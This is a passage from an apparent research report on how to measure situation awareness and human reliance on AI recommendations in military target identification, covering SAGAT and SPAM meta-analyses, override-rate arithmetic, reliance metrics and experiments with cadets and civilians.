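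Endsley devised SAGAT, so these figures deserve a close look. The 94 percent comes from 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended, with freezes during the task, an adequate sample, and separate analysis of each level or query. Across all 152 studies in which Endsley assessed SAGAT's sensitivity, the figure was 85.5 percent. That is still well above SPAM's figure, and it may better predict what an evaluator short of time will get.

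A more serious problem is that Endsley's sensitivity score gave a study full credit if at least one of its results was statistically significant, according to Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*. SAGAT often produces many results per study because evaluators analyze each query separately. If an aid has no effect and an evaluator tests ten independent queries, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one significant result is 40 percent. The score also covers only studies in which researchers expected a difference, so it measures SAGAT's hit rate but not its false-alarm rate, which is how often SAGAT shows a difference when none exists.

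### The Army's lower estimate

Bakdash (2021) and five colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory examined how closely situation awareness is related to performance. They collected 678 effects from 77 papers, covering ten measures of awareness. The average correlation was 0.26, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

Squaring the correlation of 0.26 shows that about 7 percent of the variation in performance scores goes with variation in awareness scores. If two operators are picked at random, the one with the higher awareness score will also have the higher performance score about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance, assuming both scores follow a bell curve.

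The effects also vary widely around the average. The researchers estimated that individual effects could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. At 0.60, awareness would account for 36 percent of the variation in performance, while at −0.15, operators with better awareness would perform slightly worse. The researchers concluded that improving awareness may not meaningfully improve performance, and that the main theories of situation awareness may need revision.

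### Whether the two results conflict

The meta-analyses do conflict on how strongly awareness predicts performance. Bakdash and colleagues showed why in a 2020 critique, published after Endsley's paper appeared online but before its print date. They re-examined 38 of the 46 papers Endsley had used for this question and found 241 reported correlations. Endsley's method kept only those that were significant or nearly so. Her filtered results averaged 0.46, while all 241 correlations averaged 0.29.

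The filter guarantees a high average because it drops every correlation that falls short of significance. The typical study had 24 participants, so a correlation had to reach about 0.27 to count as even marginally significant, and the average for such a study can't be lower than that, whatever the true correlation is. The typical paper also reported three correlations. If the true correlation is 0.29, one test on 24 people has a 41 percent chance of reaching significance, but there is a 79 percent chance that at least one of three tests will. Under Endsley's scoring, the measure would count as predictive in all of those cases.

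Endsley filtered the correlations because not all awareness is relevant to every measure of performance, which is a fair point. An operator's knowledge of aircraft altitudes may help avoid collisions but have no effect on fuel use, so averaging the two correlations would understate the benefit. But a researcher has to decide which pairs are relevant before seeing the results, because if significance determines relevance, no result can count against the theory.

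The critique was not based on a systematic search of the literature, and it included ten papers that treated repeated measurements of the same people as if they came from different people. It also left out 139 results that papers had mentioned without giving figures, generally because they weren't significant. Including them would probably have lowered the average further. The 2021 Army meta-analysis, which was based on a systematic search, produced a similar figure of 0.26.

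A better argument for the construct is that measurement error weakens any correlation. If the awareness scores have a reliability of 0.5 and the performance scores 0.7, where 1 means no random error, a true correlation of 0.44 would appear as 0.26. So the true relationship between awareness and performance may be stronger than the Army's average correlation. But evaluators have only the observed scores, and the Army researchers measured how well those scores predict performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a newer meta-analysis of 87 studies, also found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance.

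Only Endsley's meta-analysis addresses sensitivity, so the two don't conflict on it. SAGAT could reliably detect that one display leaves operators better informed than another even if being better informed has little effect on the mission. In both meta-analyses, SAGAT and SPAM predict performance to a similar extent, as Green and colleagues note. If an AI aid raises SAGAT scores, an evaluator can reasonably say that crews knew more about the situation, but has to measure separately whether they fought better.

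### Memory and interruption

The oldest objection to SAGAT is that blanking the displays turns it into a memory test. Endsley replies that operators could answer for five or six minutes into a freeze without their memory fading, and that SAGAT scores showed no relationship with working memory across studies. This addresses forgetting, but not information that operators never tried to memorize because it was always on the screen. An operator with an AI aid may well look at the labels when needed instead of memorizing them. SAGAT would score this as a lack of awareness, whereas SPAM would not, because it keeps the displays visible. A tester with time for both could therefore learn whether an operator is unaware of the information or is relying on the display for it.

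Critics also object that freezes disrupt the task. Endsley tested this with six former military fighter pilots, who flew 90 simulated missions against four computer-controlled aircraft. In a third of the missions the pilots knew that no freeze would come. In another third they expected a freeze that never came, and in the rest they expected a freeze and got one that lasted two minutes. They shot down almost the same number of aircraft in all three conditions. They lost slightly more of their own when they expected a freeze that didn't come, though the difference was not significant.

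A non-significant result from six pilots doesn't rule out a modest effect. In Endsley's later meta-analysis, none of 11 studies found that SAGAT harmed performance or raised workload, while six of the 15 studies that examined SPAM found such a problem. Bakdash and colleagues object that this count also treats a non-significant result as no effect. Still, if small studies could detect SPAM's effects but not SAGAT's, SAGAT is probably the less disruptive of the two.

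Nadine Sarter and David Woods raised a subtler objection in 1995, which neither set of studies answers, that the questions themselves may change what operators know. A pilot asked to estimate the remaining fuel may watch the gauge more closely afterward. This matters a good deal in tests of AI aids, because an operator asked which data a label rests on may start checking the data and then accept fewer wrong labels than a crew in the field would. As a precaution, Endsley suggests running half the missions without freezes. The evaluator could take measures of reliance from that half and compare them with the other half to see whether the questions changed operators' behavior.

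### Other tools and brain signals

SAGAT, SPAM and SART are among 38 situation-awareness tools that appear in 14 systematic reviews, which together cover at least 477 studies. The tools include self-ratings, observer ratings, probes and physiological measures. Two-thirds of them have been used with healthcare workers, and most have little evidence of validity. SAGAT has the most evidence, so it is usually recommended for simulations, but much of that evidence comes from Endsley's own reviews.

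Evidence of SAGAT's reliability is thin. In one group of nursing students, Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency among items, ranged from 0.37 to 0.72. That would be poor for a questionnaire about a single attitude, but it is less worrying for SAGAT because an operator who knows every aircraft's altitude may not know how much fuel each one has. It is still a good reason to analyze the queries separately rather than add them into one total.

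Some researchers hope to infer situation awareness from brain activity instead of asking questions. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) recorded electrical activity at the scalp (EEG) from 29 people and blood oxygen in the brain from 24, with 18 people in both groups. Participants did a multi-part computer task at three levels of difficulty, and in a fourth condition they only monitored automation. They all also answered SAGAT queries and completed the NASA-TLX. An EEG index of engagement predicted SAGAT scores even after the researchers controlled for workload, difficulty and task performance. The blood-oxygen measure did not correlate with awareness.

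The EEG result is promising because most bodily signals also reflect workload, and this one added information beyond it. But an engagement index measures a general state rather than knowledge of particular things, so it can't show when an operator is engaged with the wrong aircraft. The researchers, who include Endsley, also used SAGAT as their standard, so the index can't resolve doubts about SAGAT itself. They report that EEG could distinguish active work from monitoring with 76 percent accuracy. How good that is depends on the mix of data. If all four conditions counted equally, always guessing "active" would be right 75 percent of the time.

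Sekkati, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Physiological sensing for situational awareness*, reviewed this field for the Canadian government's research and defense laboratories. They found that eye movements, such as where people look and for how long, were most consistently linked to awareness. Many studies had small samples, sometimes fewer than 20 people, and only a minority compared the physiological signals with an established measure such as SAGAT. For now, an evaluator could use eye tracking to establish that an operator never looked at a warning, but not that an operator who looked at it understood it.

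### Why operational testers seldom freeze the action

Before most military systems enter service, they go through an operational test in which troops use them under conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. Stopping the test at random moments would destroy the realism, and it could be dangerous with aircraft in flight. Testers may also lack an answer key, because when two forces maneuver freely against each other, nobody may know exactly where everyone is.

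Testers mostly measure situation awareness with questionnaires after the test. Green and colleagues consider this inadequate and warn against relying on surveys when awareness is critical to the system. They accept a well-validated self-rating for a system that might affect awareness but isn't meant to improve it. If the system is meant to improve awareness, as most command-and-control and surveillance systems are, they want the official requirements to state which of Endsley's levels it should improve, and how. Testers should then use objective measures to compare operators on the new system with operators on the old one.

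They recommend running small tests within the larger one to make room for SAGAT or SPAM. Some participants could fly realistic missions in a simulator. Alternatively, the testers could set aside less than a day for an excursion, a more tightly controlled exercise with pauses for questions and a known position for every target. This seems a sensible compromise, although an excursion can show only what rested operators know in a simple scenario, and may miss the loss of awareness that comes on the third night of an exercise.

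Green and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no interruption. Commanders already issue lists of what they most need to know about the enemy and the surroundings (essential elements of information), and units report back on them. If a sensor operator has 50 known elements to find, testers can measure how many the operator reports, how many of the reports are correct and how long the reports take. The researchers emphasize that nobody has validated this method yet. It also has a weakness in tests of AI, because reports drafted by the software can be complete, accurate and prompt even if no person has taken in what they contain.

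Testers can also gather evidence of situation awareness from crews' conversation, without pausing the exercise. In the 1995 proceedings, Judith Orasanu described airline crews dealing with failures in a flight simulator. Captains of the better crews devoted more of their talk to the problem at hand, though they didn't talk more overall. In one scenario, all of the higher-performing crews and none of the weaker ones mentioned that they couldn't restart a failed auxiliary power unit in flight, and the weaker crews tried to restart it significantly more often. Orasanu cautioned that crews may know more than they say, and that a junior officer may hesitate to correct a captain. An operator has even less reason to speak aloud when the teammate is software that takes its input from a screen.

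### Whose awareness to measure

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile shot down a British Tornado and killed its two crew members. Salmon's later review, *Situation awareness measurement*, examined the existing techniques for use in military command and control and found that none had yet proved valid and reliable there. Measurement is difficult partly because the relevant information is spread across many people and machines. *State-of-science*, by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, sorts the main models of situation awareness into models of individuals, teams and whole systems, and suggests matching the model to the problem.

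Under the team model, each member needs the awareness that their own job requires. A tester would question each person about their own tasks. For an AI, the tester can instead freeze its log at the same moment and score its record of the battle against the simulator, using the same tolerance bands. If the AI tracks aircraft and the operator judges their intentions, the tester should use a different set of queries for each. The tester can then tell from a low score which member lacks the information for its part of the work.

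Shared awareness concerns only the information that two team members both need. To measure it during a freeze, the tester compares the operator's answers about that information with the AI's log, and checks both against the truth.

| Invented result | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator right | 12 | 3 |
| Operator wrong | 3 | 2 |

If the operator and the AI make the same mistake on the last two items, they agree on 14 of the 20, or 70 percent, but only 12 of those answers are correct. Scoring agreement alone would reward an operator for copying the AI's errors, so the tester should count only the items that both have right. The three items that the operator has right and the AI has wrong are also valuable because they give the operator a chance to correct the AI, though whether the operator does so is a question about reliance.

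Distributed awareness belongs to the whole system of people, software and displays. On this view, whether information reaches whoever needs it in time matters more than what any one member knows. A tester could insert an event, such as an airliner straying off course, and track information about it from the sensor to the AI, the display, the operator and the missile crew, recording when it reaches each point and where it stops. This works without a freeze, so it suits operational tests, and it can expose faults that no individual's score would reveal. For example, the AI may detect the airliner at once but list it on a page that the operator seldom opens.

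Researchers have developed few tools for measuring awareness at this level, and most work so far has modeled the flow of information rather than measured awareness directly. Crediting the system with knowledge that no person has is also risky. If the airliner's identity is in the AI's log and on the screen, the system in some sense holds that information, but an operator who hasn't read it can still approve the shot. When a person has the authority to fire, the tester still needs to question that person.

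## Reliance and override rates: what the counts mean

An operator who notices that an AI label is wrong still has to reject it. Evaluators study this step by counting what people do with each recommendation. The override rate, the share of recommendations that the human rejects or changes, is the easiest measure to get from a system's logs. A high or low rate can be good or bad, depending on which recommendations the human overrides, so evaluators cannot tell healthy skepticism from rubber-stamping by the rate alone.

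### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Reliance is what a person does with a recommendation, and trust, an attitude, is only one influence on it. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) lists others, including time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's own ratings of how much they relied on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice. The ratings accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in behavior, so a questionnaire can't replace a log of decisions.

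An override rate is easy to calculate because the evaluator doesn't need to know which advice was right. Without that information, however, the evaluator can't judge whether reliance was appropriate.

### Two teams with the same override rate

Suppose two teams each receive 1,000 recommendations, and each recommendation is one of two options, such as hostile or friendly. The software is right 900 times.

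| Invented result | Selective team | Indiscriminate team |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 20 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Final decisions correct | 96% | 82% |

With only two options, overriding a wrong recommendation always gives the right answer, and overriding a right one always gives the wrong answer. The number of correct decisions is therefore 900, plus the overrides of wrong recommendations, minus the overrides of right ones. The selective team made 960 correct decisions and the indiscriminate team made 820. The indiscriminate team rejected a tenth of the wrong advice and a tenth of the right advice, as it would have on average by choosing 100 recommendations to override at random. Accepting every recommendation would have given it 900 correct decisions.

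Schoeffer and colleagues worked out the general limits on final accuracy for a given software accuracy and override rate. When the software is right 90 percent of the time and people override 10 percent of its advice, final accuracy can be anywhere from 80 to 100 percent. The range is wider when the software is less accurate. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that when people follow two-thirds of the advice from software that is right two-thirds of the time, their final accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3 to 100 percent.

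Overriding too often also makes even the most skilled team less accurate than the software alone. If 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, at most 100 overrides can be correct, so a team that overrides more than 200 must make more wrong overrides than correct ones.

In a two-option task, an evaluator who knows the override rate, the software's accuracy and the team's final accuracy can calculate the missing counts. Correct overrides, as a share of all recommendations, equal half of (override rate + final accuracy − AI accuracy). For the selective team, that is half of (10 + 96 − 90), or 8 percent. Schoeffer and colleagues applied this reasoning to a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which the software was right about 67 percent of the time. In one condition, participants overrode 14.1 percent of its advice. Correct overrides accounted for 4.1 percentage points of that, less than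 the roughly 4.6 expected from overriding at random.

People who can't tell right advice from wrong can also look skilled in a small trial. If software gets seven of ten recommendations right and a person accepts seven of the ten at random, the person has an 18 percent chance of outscoring the software.

### Why a falling override rate is ambiguous

The override rate depends on the software as well as on the people:

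override rate = *a* × *u* + (1 − *a*) × *w*

Here *a* is the software's accuracy, *u* is the share of correct advice that people reject, and *w* is the share of wrong advice that they reject. A team with perfect judgment would have a *u* of 0 and a *w* of 1, so its override rate would equal the software's error rate.

Suppose a crew's override rate falls from 9.8 to 2.8 percent over a year. The table shows two ways in which this could happen.

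| | At the start | Software improves | Crew stops checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI accuracy (*a*) | 90% | 99% | 90% |
| Right advice rejected (*u*) | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong advice rejected (*w*) | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| Override rate | 9.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Final accuracy, two options | 96.2% | 97.8% | 89.2% |

In the middle column, the crew behaves as before but has fewer errors to catch. In the last column, it accepts nine out of ten wrong recommendations and does slightly worse than the software alone. A commander who saw only the override rate could not tell these two cases apart. A rule that crews must override at least 5 percent of recommendations, to prove they are paying attention, would penalize the crew with the better software.

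The evaluator therefore needs *u* and *w* separately, and *w* gets harder to measure as software improves. At 99 percent accuracy, 1,000 recommendations contain only ten errors. If the crew catches eight of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for *w* runs from about 44 to 97 percent. The evaluator could plant extra errors, but people adapt to how often errors occur. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Carragher and Hancock in which participants adjusted their reliance to the software's accuracy without being told what it was. A crew that sees an error every few minutes in a trial may be more watchful than it would be after a month without one.

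### What the person would have decided alone

A person who accepts a recommendation may have been persuaded by it or have reached the same answer independently. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that researchers can't infer reliance when a person's initial decision and the advice agree. To separate influence from agreement, many experimenters ask for an initial decision, show the advice and then ask for a final decision. Each of these three can be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations.

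*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, the 2026 review, groups 22 studies under three views of reliance. The traditional view is based only on whether the final decision was right, given the advice. The appropriateness view, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, covers only cases in which only the person or only the software was right at first. In the dominance view, from Cabitza and colleagues in the same year, the software's influence is classed as beneficial or detrimental.

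| First decision | AI advice | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
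| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

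Ten of the studies used the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. The dominance labels are the most confusing of the three sets. For example, "beneficial over-reliance" is the table's label for when a person drops a wrong answer for the software's right one, even though this is what the designers hoped for.

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives formulas for two measures of appropriate reliance. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases with a wrong initial answer and right advice in which the person switched to the right answer. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases with a right initial answer and wrong advice in which the person's final answer was still right. An ideal user scores 1 on both.

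The choice of view can change the result greatly. Suppose the software is again right on 900 of 1,000 two-option cases, and an operator makes a first decision on each.

| Invented result | Cases | Final decisions right |
|---|---|---|
| Both right at first | 740 | 740 |
| Operator wrong, AI right | 160 | 120 |
| Operator right, AI wrong | 60 | 45 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 0 |

RAIR is 120 ÷ 160, or 75 percent, and RSR is 45 ÷ 60, also 75 percent. Under the appropriateness view, wrong advice misled the operator in 25 percent of the cases where it could have. Under the traditional view, the operator accepted 55 of 100 wrong recommendations, an over-reliance rate of 55 percent. The rates differ because the traditional view includes the 40 cases in which both the operator and the software were wrong. The advice didn't cause the operator's mistakes in those cases, so a designer who wants to know how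 the software influences people should exclude them. But they should be included if a commander wants to know how many of the software's errors the operator fails to catch.

Even the review defines over-reliance in two ways. The definition in its table includes every wrong recommendation that the person follows in their final decision. The one in its appendix includes only correct first decisions that the person changed to wrong ones, as a share of all initial disagreements. In the example above, the appendix's formula gives 15 ÷ 220, or about 7 percent. If one trial reports 7 percent over-reliance and another reports 55 percent, the denominators need to be checked before the software is compared.

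Studies need to report RAIR and RSR together, because a change that raises one often lowers the other. In an experiment, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations that included examples gave a higher RAIR than explanations based on features alone, but a lower RSR than no explanation. Both estimates were very imprecise, with confidence intervals of 0.3 to 32.9 percent for the gain in RAIR and 1.0 to 24.6 percent for the loss in RSR. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes the opposite trade-off for cognitive forcing, which is interface design that makes people think before they accept advice. It can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

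The evidence behind all these measures comes mostly from people with little at stake. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review used novices, mainly online crowd workers, on tasks such as judging hotel reviews. Seven used simulated AI, and most measured one-off interactions. The studies are useful for working out how to score reliance, but their rates are weak evidence of how a trained crew would rely on a system it has used for months.

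### What changes when people decide first

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice makes it possible to calculate RAIR and RSR, but it also changes the task. Forming an independent judgment takes time and may improve the decision, but people may then be reluctant to abandon that judgment. Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found mixed evidence on whether deciding first makes people more accurate. Schoeffer and colleagues also point out that many real workflows have no such step. For example, a drone analyst whose screen already shows a yellow box around a vehicle never makes an unaided decision about it.

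Kokje and colleagues tested the difference by asking 86 people to judge whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from software that was right 92.5 percent of the time. In one condition, the software's prediction appeared with the photographs. In another, people decided first and saw the prediction only if it contradicted them.

| Share of all decisions | Prediction shown at once | Shown only after disagreement |
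|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Made the software's mistake unprompted, so saw no advice | – | 1.9% |
| Ended with the software's wrong answer | 2.1% | 2.8% |

With the new design, over-reliance, measured as acceptance of wrong advice, more than halved, but people ended up with the software's wrong answer about a third more often. When a person and the software made the same mistake, nothing on the screen prompted the person to reconsider. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions. Reporting only over-reliance would have made the new design look like a clear success.

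Agreement from one AI can lead people to reject a correct answer from another. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players in a tournament where they agreed on an answer as a team before seeing suggestions from two AI teammates. When one AI teammate repeated the team's wrong answer, under-reliance on correct suggestions rose to 64.5 percent. When neither the team nor the AI was right at first, the team still reached the right answer 5.5 percent of the time, an outcome that the appropriateness view leaves out.

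If crews doing the real job don't make a decision before seeing the software's advice, an evaluator can have them judge a separate, comparable set of cases without the software. This measures their unaided accuracy without altering the aided task, but it can't show whether the advice changed any particular decision. Schoeffer and colleagues describe a model of decision-making, built by Tejeda and colleagues and tested in experiments, that infers people's reliance without asking them for a first answer.

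### Criterion shift

An operator may accept wrong labels because the vehicles look alike or because the label makes the operator too ready to agree. Signal detection theory, a standard model of decisions under uncertainty, separates these causes. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell launchers from trucks. The criterion is how much evidence the person needs before answering "launcher." To calculate them, the evaluator converts the hit rate and the false-alarm rate into z-scores, which are positions on a bell curve (50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent about 1 and 16 percent about −1):

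sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A negative criterion means the person is biased toward answering "launcher." The evaluator does the calculation once for the vehicles the software labeled launchers and once for those it labeled trucks.

| AI label | Launchers the operator calls launchers | Trucks the operator calls launchers | Sensitivity | Criterion |
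|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher | 97.7% | 69.1% | 1.5 | −1.25 |
| Truck | 30.9% | 2.3% | 1.5 | +1.25 |

In this hypothetical case, the operator can tell the vehicles apart equally well under both labels, but the criterion shifts by 2.5 between the two. That shift measures reliance. It is zero for an operator who ignores the labels, and it grows without limit as an operator comes closer to always following them.

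The theory also gives an ideal shift of 2 × ln(*a* ÷ (1 − *a*)) ÷ sensitivity, where *a* is the software's accuracy. This assumes that launchers and trucks are equally common, that the software is equally accurate on both, and that the two kinds of mistake are equally serious. For software that is right 90 percent of the time, the ideal shift is 2.9, so this operator relies on it slightly too little. For software that is right 70 percent of the time, the ideal shift is 1.1, so the same shift would be serious over-reliance.

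The calculation needs many AI errors, since the 69.1 percent comes only from trucks that the software mislabeled. It also assumes that the operator and the software make mistakes independently, but a blurred image may cause both to err. Steyvers and Kumar point out that experiments with simulated AI often leave out this overlap, so these experiments may make human review look more effective than it would be with a real detector.

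People can score higher on appropriate reliance by becoming more willing to accept advice (a change in criterion), without getting better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants rejected wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7 percent) than without them (40.0 percent), and explanations affected acceptance about equally for right and wrong advice. Participants seem to have become more willing to agree in general, which raises the score as long as most of the advice is right.

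Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make a similar separation without bell curves. They define reliance as how often people choose the AI's answer when it differs from their own, and compare people's results with three scores:

- The baseline is the score from always following whichever is better on average, the person or the software.
- The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers and always picks the better bet.
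- The constrained benchmark is the score of the same ideal decision-maker when forced to accept the AI's answer exactly as often as the real people did.

Suppose these scores are 90, 98 and 97 percent, and the real people score 92. Combining the two sources of advice could add eight points to the baseline. The people lose one of those points because they accept AI answers too often or too rarely, and five because they accept them in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues call the first reliance loss and the second discrimination loss.

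Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that the AI's explanations didn't help because people relied on it too much. The reanalysis found that people did accept the AI's answers too often, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from misjudging which answers to accept. Warning these people to trust the AI less would have barely improved their performance, whereas showing them where it tended to fail might have helped. The main analysis sets a very high standard because it treats the correct answer to each question as knowable, but a version with a more realistic standard led to the same conclusions.

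Unlike most researchers, Guo and colleagues also use "over-reliance" to mean accepting AI answers more often than the ideal decision-maker would, so a single wrong acceptance need not be a mistake. If an air-defense operator has five seconds and no other information, and the software is right in 95 percent of the cases in which they disagree, accepting its answer is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. The evaluator should still record the wrong acceptance, because the operator may have hit a friendly aircraft.

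### Alarms and silence

Override rates cover only cases in which the software recommends something. Many military aids are alarms, which signal a possible threat and are otherwise silent. Alarm researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance in a narrower sense, which is taking no action when it is silent.

Suppose an aid monitors 1,000 aircraft tracks, 20 of them hostile. It raises an alarm for 18 of the hostile tracks and for 98 of the 980 harmless ones. It has classified 90 percent of the tracks correctly, but only 18 of its 116 alarms, or 16 percent, are real. When it stays silent, it is right 882 times out of 884. An operator should therefore check every alarm before acting on it but can usually trust the aid's silence, though the two hostile aircraft it missed could be the most dangerous. A single reliance score for this operator would average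 two different behaviors, checking alarms and trusting silence.

The balance between misses and false alarms depends on where the designers set the alarm's threshold. If they lower it until the aid catches all 20 hostile tracks, it may also sound for 200 harmless ones, and operators who have chased dozens of false alarms may respond slowly to the next alarm. If they raise it, each alarm is more believable, but the aid is more likely to miss hostile tracks. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) examines how an aid's bias toward one type of error affects people's trust and behavior in a simulated drone collision-avoidance task.

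Compliance with an aid's alarms is easy to log, but reliance on its silence is harder because the operator typically does nothing. To measure it, an evaluator can record how often the operator looks at the raw sensor picture between alarms, or insert targets that the aid will miss and count how many the operator finds. The same problem arises with software that draws boxes around possible targets, because a reviewer who looks only at the boxes can have an excellent record of overriding false ones and still miss an unmarked launcher.

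People also rely on software when they let it act without seeing its output first. In the quiz tournament, teams could mute an AI teammate to stop it from answering on its own. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting. But 73 percent of the muting decisions came later than the best moment, which Gor and colleagues worked out in hindsight, and by then the AI might already have lost the team points. For software that acts on its own, an evaluator can measure when the crew switches it off and what it did before then.

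### Plans that people edit

All these measures require a right answer, and most require a clear yes or no. When a language model drafts a course of action, such as which aircraft to send, when and by what route, there is usually neither. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) notes that such output can be partly correct or a matter of judgment. Two good planners might prefer different routes, and which is better may depend on how the enemy responds. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of advice on personal and moral questions, cites evidence that people who agree with an AI's conclusion can become less careful in checking its reasoning. A planner who likes the proposed route may not check the fuel calculation behind it.

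Planners also tend to edit a draft rather than accept or reject it. If any change counts as an override, moving a takeoff by two minutes counts the same as choosing a different target. But if only outright rejection counts, a draft is recorded as accepted even when the planner rewrites nine-tenths of it.

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, propose measuring how much of the work a person hands over. They record the person's screen and keystrokes and divide the activity into steps. For each step done with AI help, a language model estimates how many steps an average person would have needed without it. If the whole job took 12 steps with AI and would have taken 20 without, the score is (20 − 12) ÷ 20, or 0.4. They also sort what the person does with the output into four levels: reusing it directly, adapting it, questioning it or rejecting it.

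They tested the score on 40 freelance programmers, giving half of them one hour for a task and the other half four hours. Because earlier research had found that time pressure increases reliance, a valid measure should be higher for the one-hour group. The average offloading score was 0.45 for the one-hour group and 0.31 for the four-hour group, a statistically significant difference. The one-hour group also kept a larger share of AI-written code, 0.15 against 0.05, but that difference was not quite statistically significant. Ratings of cognitive load on the NASA-TLX hardly differed.

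This is modest support for the new score. The simpler measure moved in the same direction, and proportionally further, so 20 people per group can't establish that the offloading score is better. The score also depends on a model's prediction of how the work would have gone without AI, although human judges rated over 85 percent of a sample of the predicted steps as plausible. And it measures how much people relied on the AI, not whether that reliance was appropriate. Programmers with higher scores generally understood their finished code less well, but some with fairly high scores understood it well, apparently because they had used the AI to learn.

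An evaluator could estimate something like *u* and *w* for military plans by dividing each draft into parts. Before the trial, experts would plant a few definite flaws, such as a route that leaves too little fuel to return or a strike that breaks the rules of engagement, and agree on which other parts are sound. Suppose ten drafts contain 20 planted flaws and 100 sound parts. If planners fix 12 of the flaws, *w* is 60 percent. If they make five of the sound parts worse, they have spoiled 5 percent of the right advice. Edits that replace one good option with another would not count as fixing or spoiling anything. Independent experts could also grade the original and edited plans, without knowing which was which, to see whether the editing helped overall.

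This method works only for flaws that experts can define in advance. It can't be used to judge whether a bold plan was better than a cautious one, and it may miss a planner who fixes every fuel error but accepts the software's choice of objective without considering any other. An evaluator could test for that by having some planners sketch their own course of action before they see the draft, though asking people to decide first changes their task.

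## Experiments on AI advice in target identification and strike decisions

In most experiments on AI advice in targeting, participants choose between two answers, such as friend or enemy, or strike or hold, which avoids the problem of edited plans. Older experiments found that people accepted an aid's advice too readily. Two 2026 studies, both with military participants, report more reluctance than deference. Much of this disagreement arises because the researchers measured different things.

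### West Point cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 civilians. The cadets volunteered from an international relations course required for all cadets and took the survey in May 2025. The civilian data came from an earlier study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which ran the same experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries. The comparison included only those civilians who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

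Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft, five easier and five harder, with a limit of seven or ten seconds and parts of the image hidden. They gave a first answer, read a recommendation and then kept or changed their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described to participants as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained. The experimenters made the advice right or wrong at random. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and could not revise their answer.

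The main results cover AI advice in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft's features against a guide.

| Outcome | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Followed right advice or rejected wrong advice | 267 (51.7%) | 731 (45.9%) |
| All coded rounds | 516 | 1,592 |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias but just as reluctant as civilians to take good advice.

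### What the percentages are shares of

The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 percent understate how often participants followed wrong advice, because the totals include rounds in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the wrong-advice rounds alone. It predicts that cadets follow wrong AI advice 8.3 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and civilians 18.2 percent (15.0 to 21.3). The civilian rate is a little over twice the cadet rate in both pairs of figures, but the higher pair is the right one to compare with over-reliance rates from other trials.

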